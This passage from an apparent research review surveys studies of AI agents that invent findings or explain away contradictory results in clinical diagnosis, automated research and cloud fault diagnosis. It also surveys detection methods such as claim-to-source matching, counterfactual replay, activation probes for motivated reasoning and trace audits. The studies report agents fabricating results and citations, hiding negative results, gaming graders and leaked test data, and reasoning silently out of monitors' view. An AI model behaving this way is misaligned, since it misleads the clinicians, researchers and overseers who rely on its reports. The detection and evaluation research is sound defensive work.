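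The people who judge the findings shouldn't know which result the agent received. Such blinding is feasible with clinical text. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians evaluated summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them, and two reviewers assessed each one.

Such a study would have to be fairly large if the inventions are rare. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates of invented support after neutral and contradictory results. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

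$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. If the rate doubled from 2% to 4%, that would be about 1,140 runs per condition. This is cheap for an agent but a lot of reading for physicians, even if they only confirm the findings that software has already failed to match to a source. If the rate instead rose from 2% to 20%, about 45 runs per condition would be enough, so even a small pilot could tell whether the problem is common.

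Researchers could use the same runs to measure how often clinicians notice invented findings. They would give the agent's finished case summaries to doctors, half of them with the patient's record and half without, and ask them to mark any finding they doubted. Since the researchers would already know which findings had no source, they could calculate what share the doctors caught and how much the record helped.

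## Invented and selective evidence in automated research and fault diagnosis

Agents also form a hypothesis, test it and draw a conclusion when they do scientific research or diagnose computer failures. In both jobs the code, data and logs stay on disk, so a reviewer can compare an agent's claims with the evidence it had. This helps to distinguish agents that invent evidence from those that misuse real evidence.

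### One hundred research tasks

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks built from published papers. Each task described what the field already believed and what remained unexplained, but not what the paper had found. The agent had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments in code, analyse the results, write a paper and review it. Eight models attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended and gave the agent no score by which to judge its progress.

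The team judged the runs in three steps:

1. Experts read complete runs and sorted the problems they saw into 45 kinds of failure.
2. A judge agent, running on Claude Opus 5, read the code, data, logs and final paper of each run and listed problems, each with checkable evidence such as a line number or an exact value.
3. A second pass matched each problem to one of the 45 failures, or to none.

On 50 runs that experts also labelled, the experts had marked about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found about 81% of the failures the experts marked. The overall totals should therefore be roughly right, but Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each kind of failure, so the rate for any one kind could be well off. The setup also pushed the judge towards finding fault, because a program normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems and then asked the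 judge for at least five more.

The table shows the failures most relevant to invented and misused evidence. A run can have several.

| Type | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Made up results, such as numbers, tables or charts | 15.6% |
| Invention | Made up sources, or used data of untraceable origin | 26.4% |
| Invention | Made up citations or experimental steps while writing the paper | 39.0% |
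| Selective reporting | Exaggerated its findings and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Selective reporting | Left out a limitation that invalidates the findings | 62.2% |
| Neglect or explaining away | Acknowledged counterevidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
| Neglect or explaining away | Focused on favourable data despite failed checks and counterevidence ("confirmation bias") | 32.2% |

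Fei and colleagues class the four failures under selective reporting, neglect and explaining away among 13 failures of scientific integrity, which together make up a third of all the failures the judge found. Other common failures in this group are testing a method on the agent's own synthetic output or relying on a shortcut (69.0% of runs), measuring something other than what the task was about (68.1%), misusing statistics (51.9%), choosing a hypothesis that no result could refute (44.6%) and working backwards from a desired conclusion (39.2%). Agents tuned their work to the grader or used leaked test data in 10.1% of runs.

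### Made-up numbers and real numbers used selectively

MiniMax-M3 invented data while combining the results of several studies of weight gain. When it tried to fetch the numbers from one study, it was told they were in images it couldn't read. It then assumed that the control group had gained about 2,800 grams, used that to calculate averages for the other groups, and reported an effect as statistically significant (p = 0.047). It did label the step a "reconstruction", and some of its other numbers were real. As with Gemini 3.1 Pro's invented leukaemia mutation, the agent was filling a gap, and no result had contradicted it.

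An agent can mislead through selective reporting without inventing any numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two object-detection systems, which scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are failing scores, but the agent's headline was a 9.8-fold improvement. The scores and the ratio are real, so checking each number against its source would find no error.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, deliberately produced selective analysis. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded through defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood. The second reported no evidence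 of a link, but its confidence interval for the same increase in vitamin D ran from −0.05 to +0.06 points. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results were statistically compatible despite their seemingly opposite conclusions.

### A correct objection, dismissed

Fei and colleagues take their example of confirmation bias from another DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, in which the agent trained models to recognise slips in data it had simulated. Its main conclusion was that the hypothesis was refuted, because no model got more than 85% right. In its discussion, the agent asked whether the simulated data might be "systematically harder than real data", which would make the achievable accuracy look too low, and called this "plausible".

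That was the right objection. The agent dismissed it for three reasons, none of which answered it:

- It cited a pattern in how much frequency analysis improved the results, but the way it had built the data guaranteed that pattern.
- It cited a condition without any touch, in which accuracy was 100%. That has no bearing on how hard the slips were to detect.
- It compared two different types of model, an SVM and an LSTM, although the comparison wasn't like for like.

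The agent also had direct evidence against its headline claim. Accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version of the experiment, where the simulated slips had amplitudes of 0.4 to 1.2. In the final version, the amplitudes were around 0.15, with a lot of noise. Accuracy evidently depended on how large the agent made the slips.

Fei and colleagues think the agent engineered the negative result. That may go too far, since a perfect score on an easy simulation is a good reason to make the simulation harder. But neither version of the simulation could show how the models would do on real slips, so the agent had no basis for reporting "refuted".

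The agent explained away the contrary evidence without inventing anything. It was also protecting a negative conclusion rather than its original hypothesis.

The instructions may have encouraged this behaviour. They required the agent to name an alternative explanation and say why it had ruled it out "(or didn't)", so the agent was partly following the prompt when it raised an objection and then dismissed it. The instructions for the last stage have a similar effect, because they required the agent to add a review naming the weakest point of its paper but didn't require it to correct the paper. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw and left it uncorrected, which was the most common of the 45 failures.

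In one such run, an agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling load with 22.4% less error than a neural network. The neural network had barely learned anything and explained less than 8% of the variation in the data. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. A human author would be expected to fix this without being told, but a fairer test of the agents would include an instruction to revise the paper after reviewing it.

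### Stronger models invent less but still ignore counterevidence

Each model did 100 tasks, so the figures below are percentages of its runs.

| Model | Made-up results | Made-up citations or steps | Counterevidence ignored in the conclusion | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 14 | 56 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 27 | 68 | 31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 22 | 53 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 66 | 64 | 24 |
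| MiniMax-M3 | 19 | 42 | 73 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 58 | 44 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 39 | 66 | 29 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36 | 44 | 62 | 33 |

Rates of made-up results differ between models by a factor of 12, while rates of ignored counterevidence differ by less than a factor of two. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored counterevidence in 56 runs but made up results in only three, so at least 53 of those 56 runs contained no made-up results. Across all eight models, at least 74% of the runs with ignored counterevidence contained none. Mentioning the problem and carrying on is usually an easier way for an agent to keep its conclusion than fabricating results.

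GPT-5-mini's low rate of made-up results overstates its reliability, because it quit 44 of its runs early and so had fewer results to report.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is in the models, not the scaffolds, because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations. Their design can't establish this, since each model ran in only one scaffold. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether a better scaffold would help.

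### Finding the cause of a computer failure

Root-cause analysis is the search for the fault behind a failure. A cloud service consists of many programs that depend on one another, so symptoms often appear far from the cause. For example, an online shop's payment program may report errors because it is waiting for a database whose server has run out of disk space. An engineer or an agent works backwards from the errors using logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and records of requests between programs. Monitoring software raises an alert when something looks abnormal, such as a metric more than three standard deviations from its average.

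Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested six open models on 300 faults that researchers had deliberately introduced into two such systems. Each model received the alerts and had to propose three possible causes, stating the faulty component, the type of fault and the route it had spread along. The models worked in up to three ways. In a single pass, they also received a map of the whole system and answered at once. In ReAct, they explored the system with tools, one step at a time. In the third, they wrote a plan before using the tools.

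The team drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures from a sample of runs, then used GPT-5 to look for them in 3,073 runs. Two team members checked 30 of GPT-5's annotations, with a reported agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Four of the failures involve the agent inventing evidence or not giving up a hypothesis.

| Failure | Single pass | ReAct | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an alert, metric or log entry that isn't in the data | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
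| Treats an assumed tool result as a real one | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Settles on one suspect too early and neglects the alternatives | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |

The first row matches the definition of evidence fabrication almost exactly, and the rates are very high. But most of this fabrication probably wasn't a defence against contradictory results. It was most common in the single pass, where no later result could contradict the model. Even if every agent that kept a contradicted claim had also invented evidence, those runs would account for only 11% of the ReAct runs with invented evidence and 28% of those that began with a plan. Some agents may also have invented evidence to get around an alert they saw at the start, which the last row wouldn't capture.

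Requiring three causes per run may also have raised the rate of invented evidence. A run counts as containing invented evidence if any of its three proposals does. If each proposal were equally and independently likely to contain some, a rate of 44% per run would correspond to about 18% per proposal. The team noticed that models often "reach" for a second and third cause when they are confident in only one, and a model without real evidence for its third cause may be more likely to invent some.

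The 4.7% and 12.7% are again shares of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. Runs with early fixation or an unrevised claim were at least 45% less likely to contain the right answer. Invented evidence wasn't among the clearest predictors of a wrong answer, possibly because an agent can invent a log entry for one suspect and still name the right one elsewhere in its list. These are associations, and a fault that is hard to diagnose could cause both the fixation and the wrong answer.

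The models were also weak at the task. The best one's first answer was completely right for 31% of faults in the easier system and 3.5% in the harder one. All six are well behind current models. Fei and colleagues found rates of made-up results ranging from 3% to 36%, which suggests that a newer model could do much better.

Two other benchmarks describe similar behaviour without measuring how often it occurs. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), some agents confirmed that the connections between services were normal, which weakened their first explanation, but didn't go on to check the gateway or the configuration. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes models making up plausible causes when working from written incident reports. An invented cause is a hypothesis, not invented evidence, but automatic scoring can make it look well supported. In one case, the model blamed a generic problem with a "backend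 service, API, or database", when the real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers. The answer still scored highly because it shared many words with the correct one.

All this evidence comes from cloud software, and the rates may not apply to agents that diagnose faults in aircraft or factories. Those agents get much of their data from physical sensors, which can also fail, so they may more often have good reason to doubt a reading.

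### How these settings compare with medicine

| | Medicine | Automated research | Computer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone re-read the original data? | Yes for scans and laboratory results, no for an unrecorded examination | Yes, if the agent saved its files | Yes, for as long as the company keeps its logs |
| Does a repair reveal a wrong diagnosis? | Sometimes, and often slowly | There is usually nothing to repair, so someone has to run a new experiment | Often quickly, but a repair can work for the wrong reason |
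| What can a wrong action cost? | Permanent harm to a patient | Wasted work, or a false finding that others build on | Anything from a brief restart to a long outage or lost data |

Invented evidence should be easiest to catch in computer operations, because a reader can check whether a log entry is in the stored data. Fei and colleagues point out that research agents also leave most of the evidence against their claims in their own files. However, re-reading the files helps less when the agent simulated the data. The slip data were on disk, and the problem was how the agent had made them.

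Fa and Culjak argue that agents do well at programming because they can run each version of a program against tests and discard the ones that fail. An agent that only analyses existing data has no such check, and more analysis may give it more ways to support the same claim. An operations agent has a partial check, since it can apply a repair and see whether the errors stop. But a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis, as Gogleva and colleagues' gene networks showed. For example, restarting a program can clear memory that a bug has filled, but the errors return once the memory fills up again.

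None of these studies measured the consequences of a wrong action, and Riddell and colleagues' agents only named causes. The consequences matter more when a repair system acts on an agent's report automatically. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, warns that such reports mix measurements from tools with the model's own inferences, and that neither an engineer nor a repair system can tell them apart unless the agent's output is labelled. This matters more when the action can't be undone. An agent could reasonably restart a program on weak evidence, but before it deletes data, someone should be able to trace the reason to a real log entry. Surgery for appendicitis calls for at least the same standard, and only a new examination may be able to confirm the finding behind it.

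## Detecting a finding that no test produced

To find out whether an agent invented a finding, a reviewer compares what the agent wrote with what it received. A program can do most of this:

1. Collect the sources, meaning the history and the results that the scaffold supplied. Leave out the agent's own notes and summaries, because an invented finding may already be in them.
2. Split the agent's conclusion into claims that one can check separately. "Tender abdomen and a raised white cell count" becomes two claims.
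3. Label each claim. An observed claim describes something seen or measured in this patient. An inferred claim is a conclusion the agent drew. Background knowledge concerns diseases or tests in general.
4. Search the sources for the origin of each observed claim.
5. Mark the claim as supported if a source agrees with it, contradicted if a source disagrees, and absent if no source covers it.
6. List the observed claims behind each inference. If any of them is contradicted or absent, flag the inference too.

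Suppose that the agent in the running example writes this after its negative scan:

> The patient has had pain in the lower right abdomen for two days, is tender over the appendix, and has a white cell count of 14.2. CT shows a normal appendix, but the scan was probably done too early, and CT misses about 5% of cases. Appendicitis remains the most likely diagnosis.

The record contains the history, a normal white cell count of 8.1 and the CT report. Nobody examined the abdomen.

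| Claim | Label | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days of pain, lower right | Observed | The same, in the history | Supported |
| White cell count 14.2 | Observed | 8.1 | Contradicted |
| Tender over the appendix | Observed | No examination | Absent |
| CT shows a normal appendix | Observed | The same, in the CT report | Supported |
| The scan was too early | Inferred | Nothing that suggests this | Flagged |
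| CT misses about 5% of cases | Background | Not a matter for the record | Check against research |
| Appendicitis is most likely | Inferred | Relies on three claims that failed | Flagged |

Without the claims that failed, the note contains only the pain and the negative scan, which together put the probability of appendicitis at about 11%. The wrong white cell count might be a copying error, but the agent had no examination findings to copy, so it must have invented the tenderness.

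"Absent" is the hardest verdict to get right because it requires searching the whole record. A program that looked only for the word "tender" would miss "pain on palpation" and flag a real finding as absent. Negative findings need the same search. If the note said "no fever" but nobody had taken the patient's temperature, the correct verdict would be "absent", even though nothing in the record contradicts the claim.

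### Scoring a report by its evidence

GSAR, Kamelhar's system for reports on computer failures, automates much of this procedure. A judge model splits a report into claims and sorts them into four classes: grounded ($G$), ungrounded ($U$), contradicted ($X$) and complementary ($K$). A complementary claim offers another plausible explanation that doesn't conflict with the rest. Each claim also has a weight for its type of evidence, such as 1.0 for a direct match with a tool's output, 0.70 for negative evidence and 0.60 for an inference. If $W$ is the total weight in a class, the report's score is

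$$S = \frac{W(G)+W(K)}{W(G)+W(U)+\rho\,W(X)+W(K)}$$

where $\rho$ is a penalty for contradictions, normally set to 0.5. The score determines what happens next:

- At 0.80 or above, the report goes out unchanged.
- From 0.65 up to 0.80, a model rewrites the report without gathering more evidence.
- Below 0.65, the agents revise their plan and run more tools. They may do this twice, after which the report goes out with a warning.

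Kamelhar gives an example of a report with five claims. The claims that a processor reached 97% load (1.0) and that requests fell at the same time (0.95) are grounded. A network fault is a complementary explanation (0.85). The claim that a runaway background job was to blame is an ungrounded inference (0.60), and a log contradicts the claim that the overload was brief (0.60). The report scores 2.80/3.70, or about 0.757, so a model rewrites it and should drop or soften the last two claims.

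This formula has two weaknesses for catching invented findings. First, the penalty for a contradicted claim is only half that for an ungrounded one. If the log had not recorded how long the overload lasted, the score would have been 2.80/4.00, or 0.70. Evidence that a claim is false therefore raises the score. Second, true claims offset false ones. A report with four grounded findings and one invented finding, all of weight 1, scores 0.80 and goes out unchanged. A separate rule could fix this by holding back any report with an observed claim that has no source.

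Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a dataset of short claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia, not on real diagnostic reports. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, GSAR labelled 24% of the false claims as contradicted. RAGAS, an older single-score method, caught 63% with the same judge. HHEM, a small specialised model, caught all of them, but its developers had trained it on FEVER. Kamelhar objects that GSAR may put a false claim in the ungrounded class, which also lowers the score. That is fair, but a doctor would want to know whether a scan contradicted the note or nobody had done a scan.

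A harder test used 200 summaries from a model told to include at least one confident claim that went beyond the evidence. GPT-5.4 as judge let 135 of them through unchanged, while Claude Opus 4.7 let through 24. Kamelhar then had Opus 4.7 grade 50 of the summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged. The grades did not rise with the GSAR score (the correlation was −0.24), partly because GPT-5.4 often counted statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries with fabrications elsewhere.

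The choice of judge therefore matters at least as much as the formula. The judge can also fail unnoticed. In four of Kamelhar's runs, a login problem cut off the judge model and the software switched to a simple set of rules, but the resulting numbers looked normal. Kamelhar only simulated the rewriting and replanning steps, so the results show how often GSAR would trigger them but not whether they improve a report.

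### Replaying the case with a different result

Matching claims to sources can't catch a false interpretation of a real finding. Suppose the agent correctly reports a white cell count of 8.1 and adds that a normal count "fits early appendicitis". The number is in the record, so the claim passes. To test the interpretation, one can change the count to 15.3 and run the agent again. If the agent now writes that a raised count supports appendicitis, it is treating both results as evidence for the same diagnosis.

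At least one of those interpretations must be wrong. If $D$ is the disease and $E$ is a raised count, then

$$P(D) = P(E)\,P(D \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(D \mid \text{not } E)$$

The probability of a hypothesis before a test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so the two results can't both raise it. In the running example, the scan has a 68% chance of being positive, which would raise the probability of appendicitis from 70% to about 98%, and a 32% chance of being negative, which would lower it to about 11%. The weighted average of those two probabilities is 70%.

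In a counterfactual test, the reviewer restores the case to the point just before a key result, replays it with that result unchanged, removed or reversed, and compares the diagnosis and the reasons given for it across the replays. The patterns below assume that the original scan was negative.

| What happens when the scan becomes positive | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Confidence in appendicitis rises, and the reasons change to match | The agent uses the scan |
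| Neither the diagnosis, the confidence nor the reasons change | The agent neglects the scan |
| The agent cites the scan as support both times | The agent gives any result a favourable interpretation |
| The invented tenderness disappears | The agent invents support when a result goes against it |

The last pattern is the failure this report describes. Source matching can show that the agent invented the tenderness, but only a replay can show that it did so because the scan was negative.

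Each version needs several runs, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong, includes a placebo for this reason. It replays the agent's original action through the same restore-and-continue procedure as the altered one, and compares the two. If the appendicitis agent cited tenderness in 12 of 20 replays with the original negative scan and in 3 of 20 with the reversed, positive one, random variation would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

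The replay also has to start from the same state as the original run. For search agents, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) reuses the logged history up to one step, then deletes one document from that step's results. *ReplayRCA* re-executes every earlier action and checks that the results match the originals exactly. This confirms that the environment is the same, but not that the agent would behave as it originally did. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises earlier replay studies for not measuring how closely their replays reproduce the original runs.

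Changing a medical record is harder than deleting a document, since one altered result can conflict with the rest of the chart. A CT report of a swollen appendix makes no sense if the history shows that a surgeon removed the appendix years ago. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a way to make such changes for a system that matches patients to clinical trials. One model makes the smallest edits that remove the stated reason for a rejection, another checks the edited chart, and then the matching system runs again. Neither helper model sees the original verdict, so neither can steer the edits towards a different one.

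Tests of this kind show that models often cite findings that don't affect their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed the clinical concepts that a model had cited and checked whether its answer changed. Concepts about anatomy affected the answer most often, but only 31.8% of those cited did so. In one case involving DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, the model's answer depended on heart defects and underactive parathyroid glands. The model also cited unusual physical features and the mother's substance use, which didn't affect the answer.

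That doesn't prove that the model ignored the other 68%. If two findings each point to the same diagnosis, removing one may change nothing because the other is enough. One would have to remove both to find out. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also warns that a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. The agent might, for instance, have used the scan differently from how it described.

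Measuring how strongly a model prefers a diagnosis gives more detail than checking whether its answer changes. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removes one group of findings at a time and measures the margin by which the model favours a diagnosis. Without the skin findings, the margin for influenza rose by 3.75 in one case, and the margin for lupus fell by 7.50 in another. Rashes are common in lupus, so that margin should fall. The test shows that a finding affected the model's preference, but someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether it should have.

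A reviewer can also keep the findings fixed and change only the explanation. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a separate test from changing the observations. For example, the agent would have to explain the same normal white cell count under appendicitis and under a rival diagnosis. If the count fits the rival diagnosis better, then saying it "fits early appendicitis" was a poor reason to keep the appendicitis diagnosis.

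### Probes that detect motivated reasoning

Replaying every case many times takes a lot of compute. A detector that needs less might look for signs in the model's internal state that the model is arguing for an answer it got from somewhere else. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) built such a detector in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using a counterfactual test to create its training labels.

They gave three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer that the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. They then sorted the responses by comparing the two answers:

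- **Motivated:** the model switched to the hinted option.
- **Aligned:** the model chose the hinted option with or without the hint.
- **Resistant:** the model kept its own answer despite the hint.

A motivated response and an aligned one can look identical, since both argue for the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. They trained probes to tell motivated responses from aligned ones using the activations in the model's last layer, taken either just before or just after the reasoning. For comparison, they had GPT-5-nano judge from the full text, including the hint, whether the hint had determined the answer.

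The probe that ran before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which could read all of the reasoning. The probe that ran afterwards did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Cox and colleagues' probes predicted which answer a model would give, while these probes predict whether a hint will change the answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also checked how well a probe could recover the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. For Qwen on one set of questions, accuracy was 99% at the start, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. A monitor that sampled only the middle of the reasoning would miss this.

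The comparison doesn't establish that probes beat text monitors in general, because GPT-5-nano is a small model and a stronger one might have done better on the same text. Mirtaheri and Belkin also acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes use. A probe might partly be measuring uncertainty, since a model is more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure. They also acknowledge that the results may not carry over to tasks without explicit hints. A diagnostic agent usually gets its hypothesis from the patient's history, though a referral for "suspected appendicitis" is fairly close to a hint.

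False alarms would be a problem. The early probe's AUC for distinguishing motivated responses from all others ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. At the top of that range, a probe might catch 75% of motivated runs and wrongly flag 25% of the rest. If 40 of 1,000 runs were motivated, it would flag 30 of those and 240 others, so only one flag in nine would be right. The probe also flags a whole run without identifying which statement is false. It could help a hospital or developer choose which notes to check against the record first, but only with access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide.

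### What auditors find in the full trace

Most reviewers have only text to work with, and which text they get matters a great deal. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. They took 50 claims from its final report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditing agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol then had to find the altered claims.

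They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were altered) with recall (the share of altered claims that it flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The auditor scored 0.965 with the full trace and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor probably flagged very few when it had only the report. A reader has little reason to suspect an altered number in a well-written report.

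A trace also has to be easy to search. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other research systems whose records were less organised, and the auditors did worse. In one report, the researchers changed the share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary pointed to another file instead of giving the true figure. In another report, the researchers deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, and all three audits missed the deletion. Checking a report's claims one by one can't reveal an omission like this, so a reviewer has to start from the trace and look for important results that the report leaves out.

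The team also gave eight human reviewers an hour each to find errors it had inserted into a paper. The four with only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors, while the four who also had the auditing agent and the saved records found an average of 3.5. The groups were very small, and the design can't separate the benefit of the agent from that of the records. The agent also made mistakes, and it withdrew one error it had reported after a reviewer used a figure in the paper to challenge it.

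Checking the reports in these experiments is easier than checking a diagnostic agent, because the researchers altered only the reports and left the correct values in the traces. When an agent invents a finding during a case, the invention also appears in the trace, so the auditor has to exclude the agent's own notes from the sources it checks against.

Traces may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's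 *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Models that learn to predict text better during pretraining can also reason better without writing anything down, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). This ability will probably keep improving as pretraining improves.

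The tests used mathematics, so they don't show how often diagnostic agents reason silently. If an agent did, a reviewer would lose the text in which it explains away a scan or talks itself into a diagnosis. Two checks would still work because they don't depend on an honest account of the agent's reasoning. The reviewer could match claims in the final note to sources, and could run the counterfactual test, which needs only the inputs and the answers.

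### When the benchmark invents the test results

All of these checks work only if the results given to the agent are real. When an agent requests a test that no doctor ordered, LA-CDM's scaffold reports the result as unavailable, but some benchmarks have a language model write a plausible one. The agent can then quote that result accurately, and source matching will mark it as supported even though no test produced it.

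Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, compared such simulated results with real ones, using 27,489 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. They trained a statistical judge on real laboratory results to predict which of 50 groups of diagnoses a patient had. They then gave it real and simulated results for the same patients. If $\bar p$ is the average probability that the judge gives to the correct group, the share of diagnostic information that a simulator keeps is

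$$\text{retention} = \frac{\bar p_{\text{simulated}} - 1/50}{\bar p_{\text{real}} - 1/50}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated results are as informative as real ones, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. General-purpose models instructed to act as the laboratory scored between 0.16 and 0.62, depending on the model and the judge. Models trained on real patient records scored between 0.70 and 0.84.

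In these tests, giving the simulator the diagnosis made the judge at most 1.4 percentage points more accurate, although benchmark designers have worried mainly that a simulator would give the diagnosis away. A more serious problem for studying contradictory results is that a simulator can change a patient's normal result to an abnormal one when most people with the disease have an abnormal result. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 61% of these normal results when it had the patient's history and diagnosis, and 39% when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint.

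Those unusual normal results are the ones that contradict a correct diagnosis. Without them, an agent that drops its diagnosis after any negative test looks as good as one that weighs the test properly. A benchmark with tidied results may also make agents look more accurate. Among 175 patients whose diseases doctors usually identify from blood and urine tests, a Qwen agent had the correct group among its top five answers 8 percentage points more often with simulated results than with real ones. Zhu and colleagues chose this subset after the main experiment, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

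The patient description can mislead even more than the simulator can. Benchmark designers often base it on a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after learning the diagnosis. Four models identified the correct group for 25.4% of patients from information recorded on arrival, and for 39.7% from summaries in the benchmark's style. Removing the names of diseases didn't close the gap. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the arrival records lacked the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. But if the summary already points to the diagnosis, the agent's first hypothesis will be right more often than it would be in a hospital, so the benchmark will contain fewer cases in which a test contradicts a wrong hypothesis.

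Zhu and colleagues tested only open models they could run locally, and only laboratory results. A simulated CT report could distort a case more, because it is free text and its wording can vary in strength.

Clinicians can write the missing results instead. More than 35 clinicians helped build and evaluate the 333 cases in *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each of which has stored findings. A model therefore doesn't have to make up results during the run, but a request for information that nobody wrote may still return a default value, and if that default is "normal", the result is an invented negative test.

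The simplest remedy is to have the scaffold label every result as recorded, written by a clinician, simulated or default, and keep that label in the trace. Researchers could then count contradictions from real tests separately from those a simulator produced. In a hospital, the checker should accept only recorded results as sources.

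## Agent designs and training that make a hypothesis give way

A checker can only catch an invented finding after the agent has written it, and by then the agent may already have chosen a treatment based on it. Designers have also tried to change the agent so that it abandons a hypothesis when a result contradicts it. Some make the agent state in advance what would refute the hypothesis. Others restrict what counts as an observation, have the agent keep considering rival hypotheses, or train the model to admit doubt.

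### Stating in advance what would refute the hypothesis

An agent that decides what a negative scan means only after reading it can nearly always reconcile the scan with appendicitis. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, hand that decision to an ordinary program. The language model proposes a hypothesis together with the readings it expects. The program compares these with the current readings and marks each condition as true, false or unknown. The hypothesis then gets a status:

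$$\text{status} = \begin{cases} \text{refuted} & \text{if any condition is false} \\ \text{confirmed} & \text{if every condition is true} \\ \text{open} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In their worked example, a factory machine has stopped. According to an old maintenance record, a similar machine once stopped because the storage unit feeding it was empty and no new material was arriving. Refilling the unit fixed the problem. If the agent proposes the same explanation for the new machine, it has to adopt both conditions.

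| Plates in storage | Material arriving | Status of "the storage ran out" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not inspected yet | Open |
| 0 | No | Confirmed |
| 0 | Yes | Refuted |
| 5 | Not inspected yet | Refuted |

In the third row, an agent arguing in free text could still point to the empty storage and keep defending its hypothesis, but here the program has already refuted that hypothesis. The agent may inspect at any time, but the program endorses a repair only if a confirmed hypothesis supports it. If a repair fails to fix the fault, the program refutes the hypothesis behind it. The program also treats a reading as unknown until it has been taken, regardless of what the model writes about it.

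Lee and colleagues tested OntoAct in simulated factories built in the game Factorio, each with one hidden fault and a set of old maintenance records. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, OntoAct repaired 83% of 36 medium-sized factories. The best alternative, an agent called IfR that works from rules in ordinary language, repaired 67%. OntoAct also made 2.4 repairs per factory that didn't solve the problem, compared with 11.9 for IfR.

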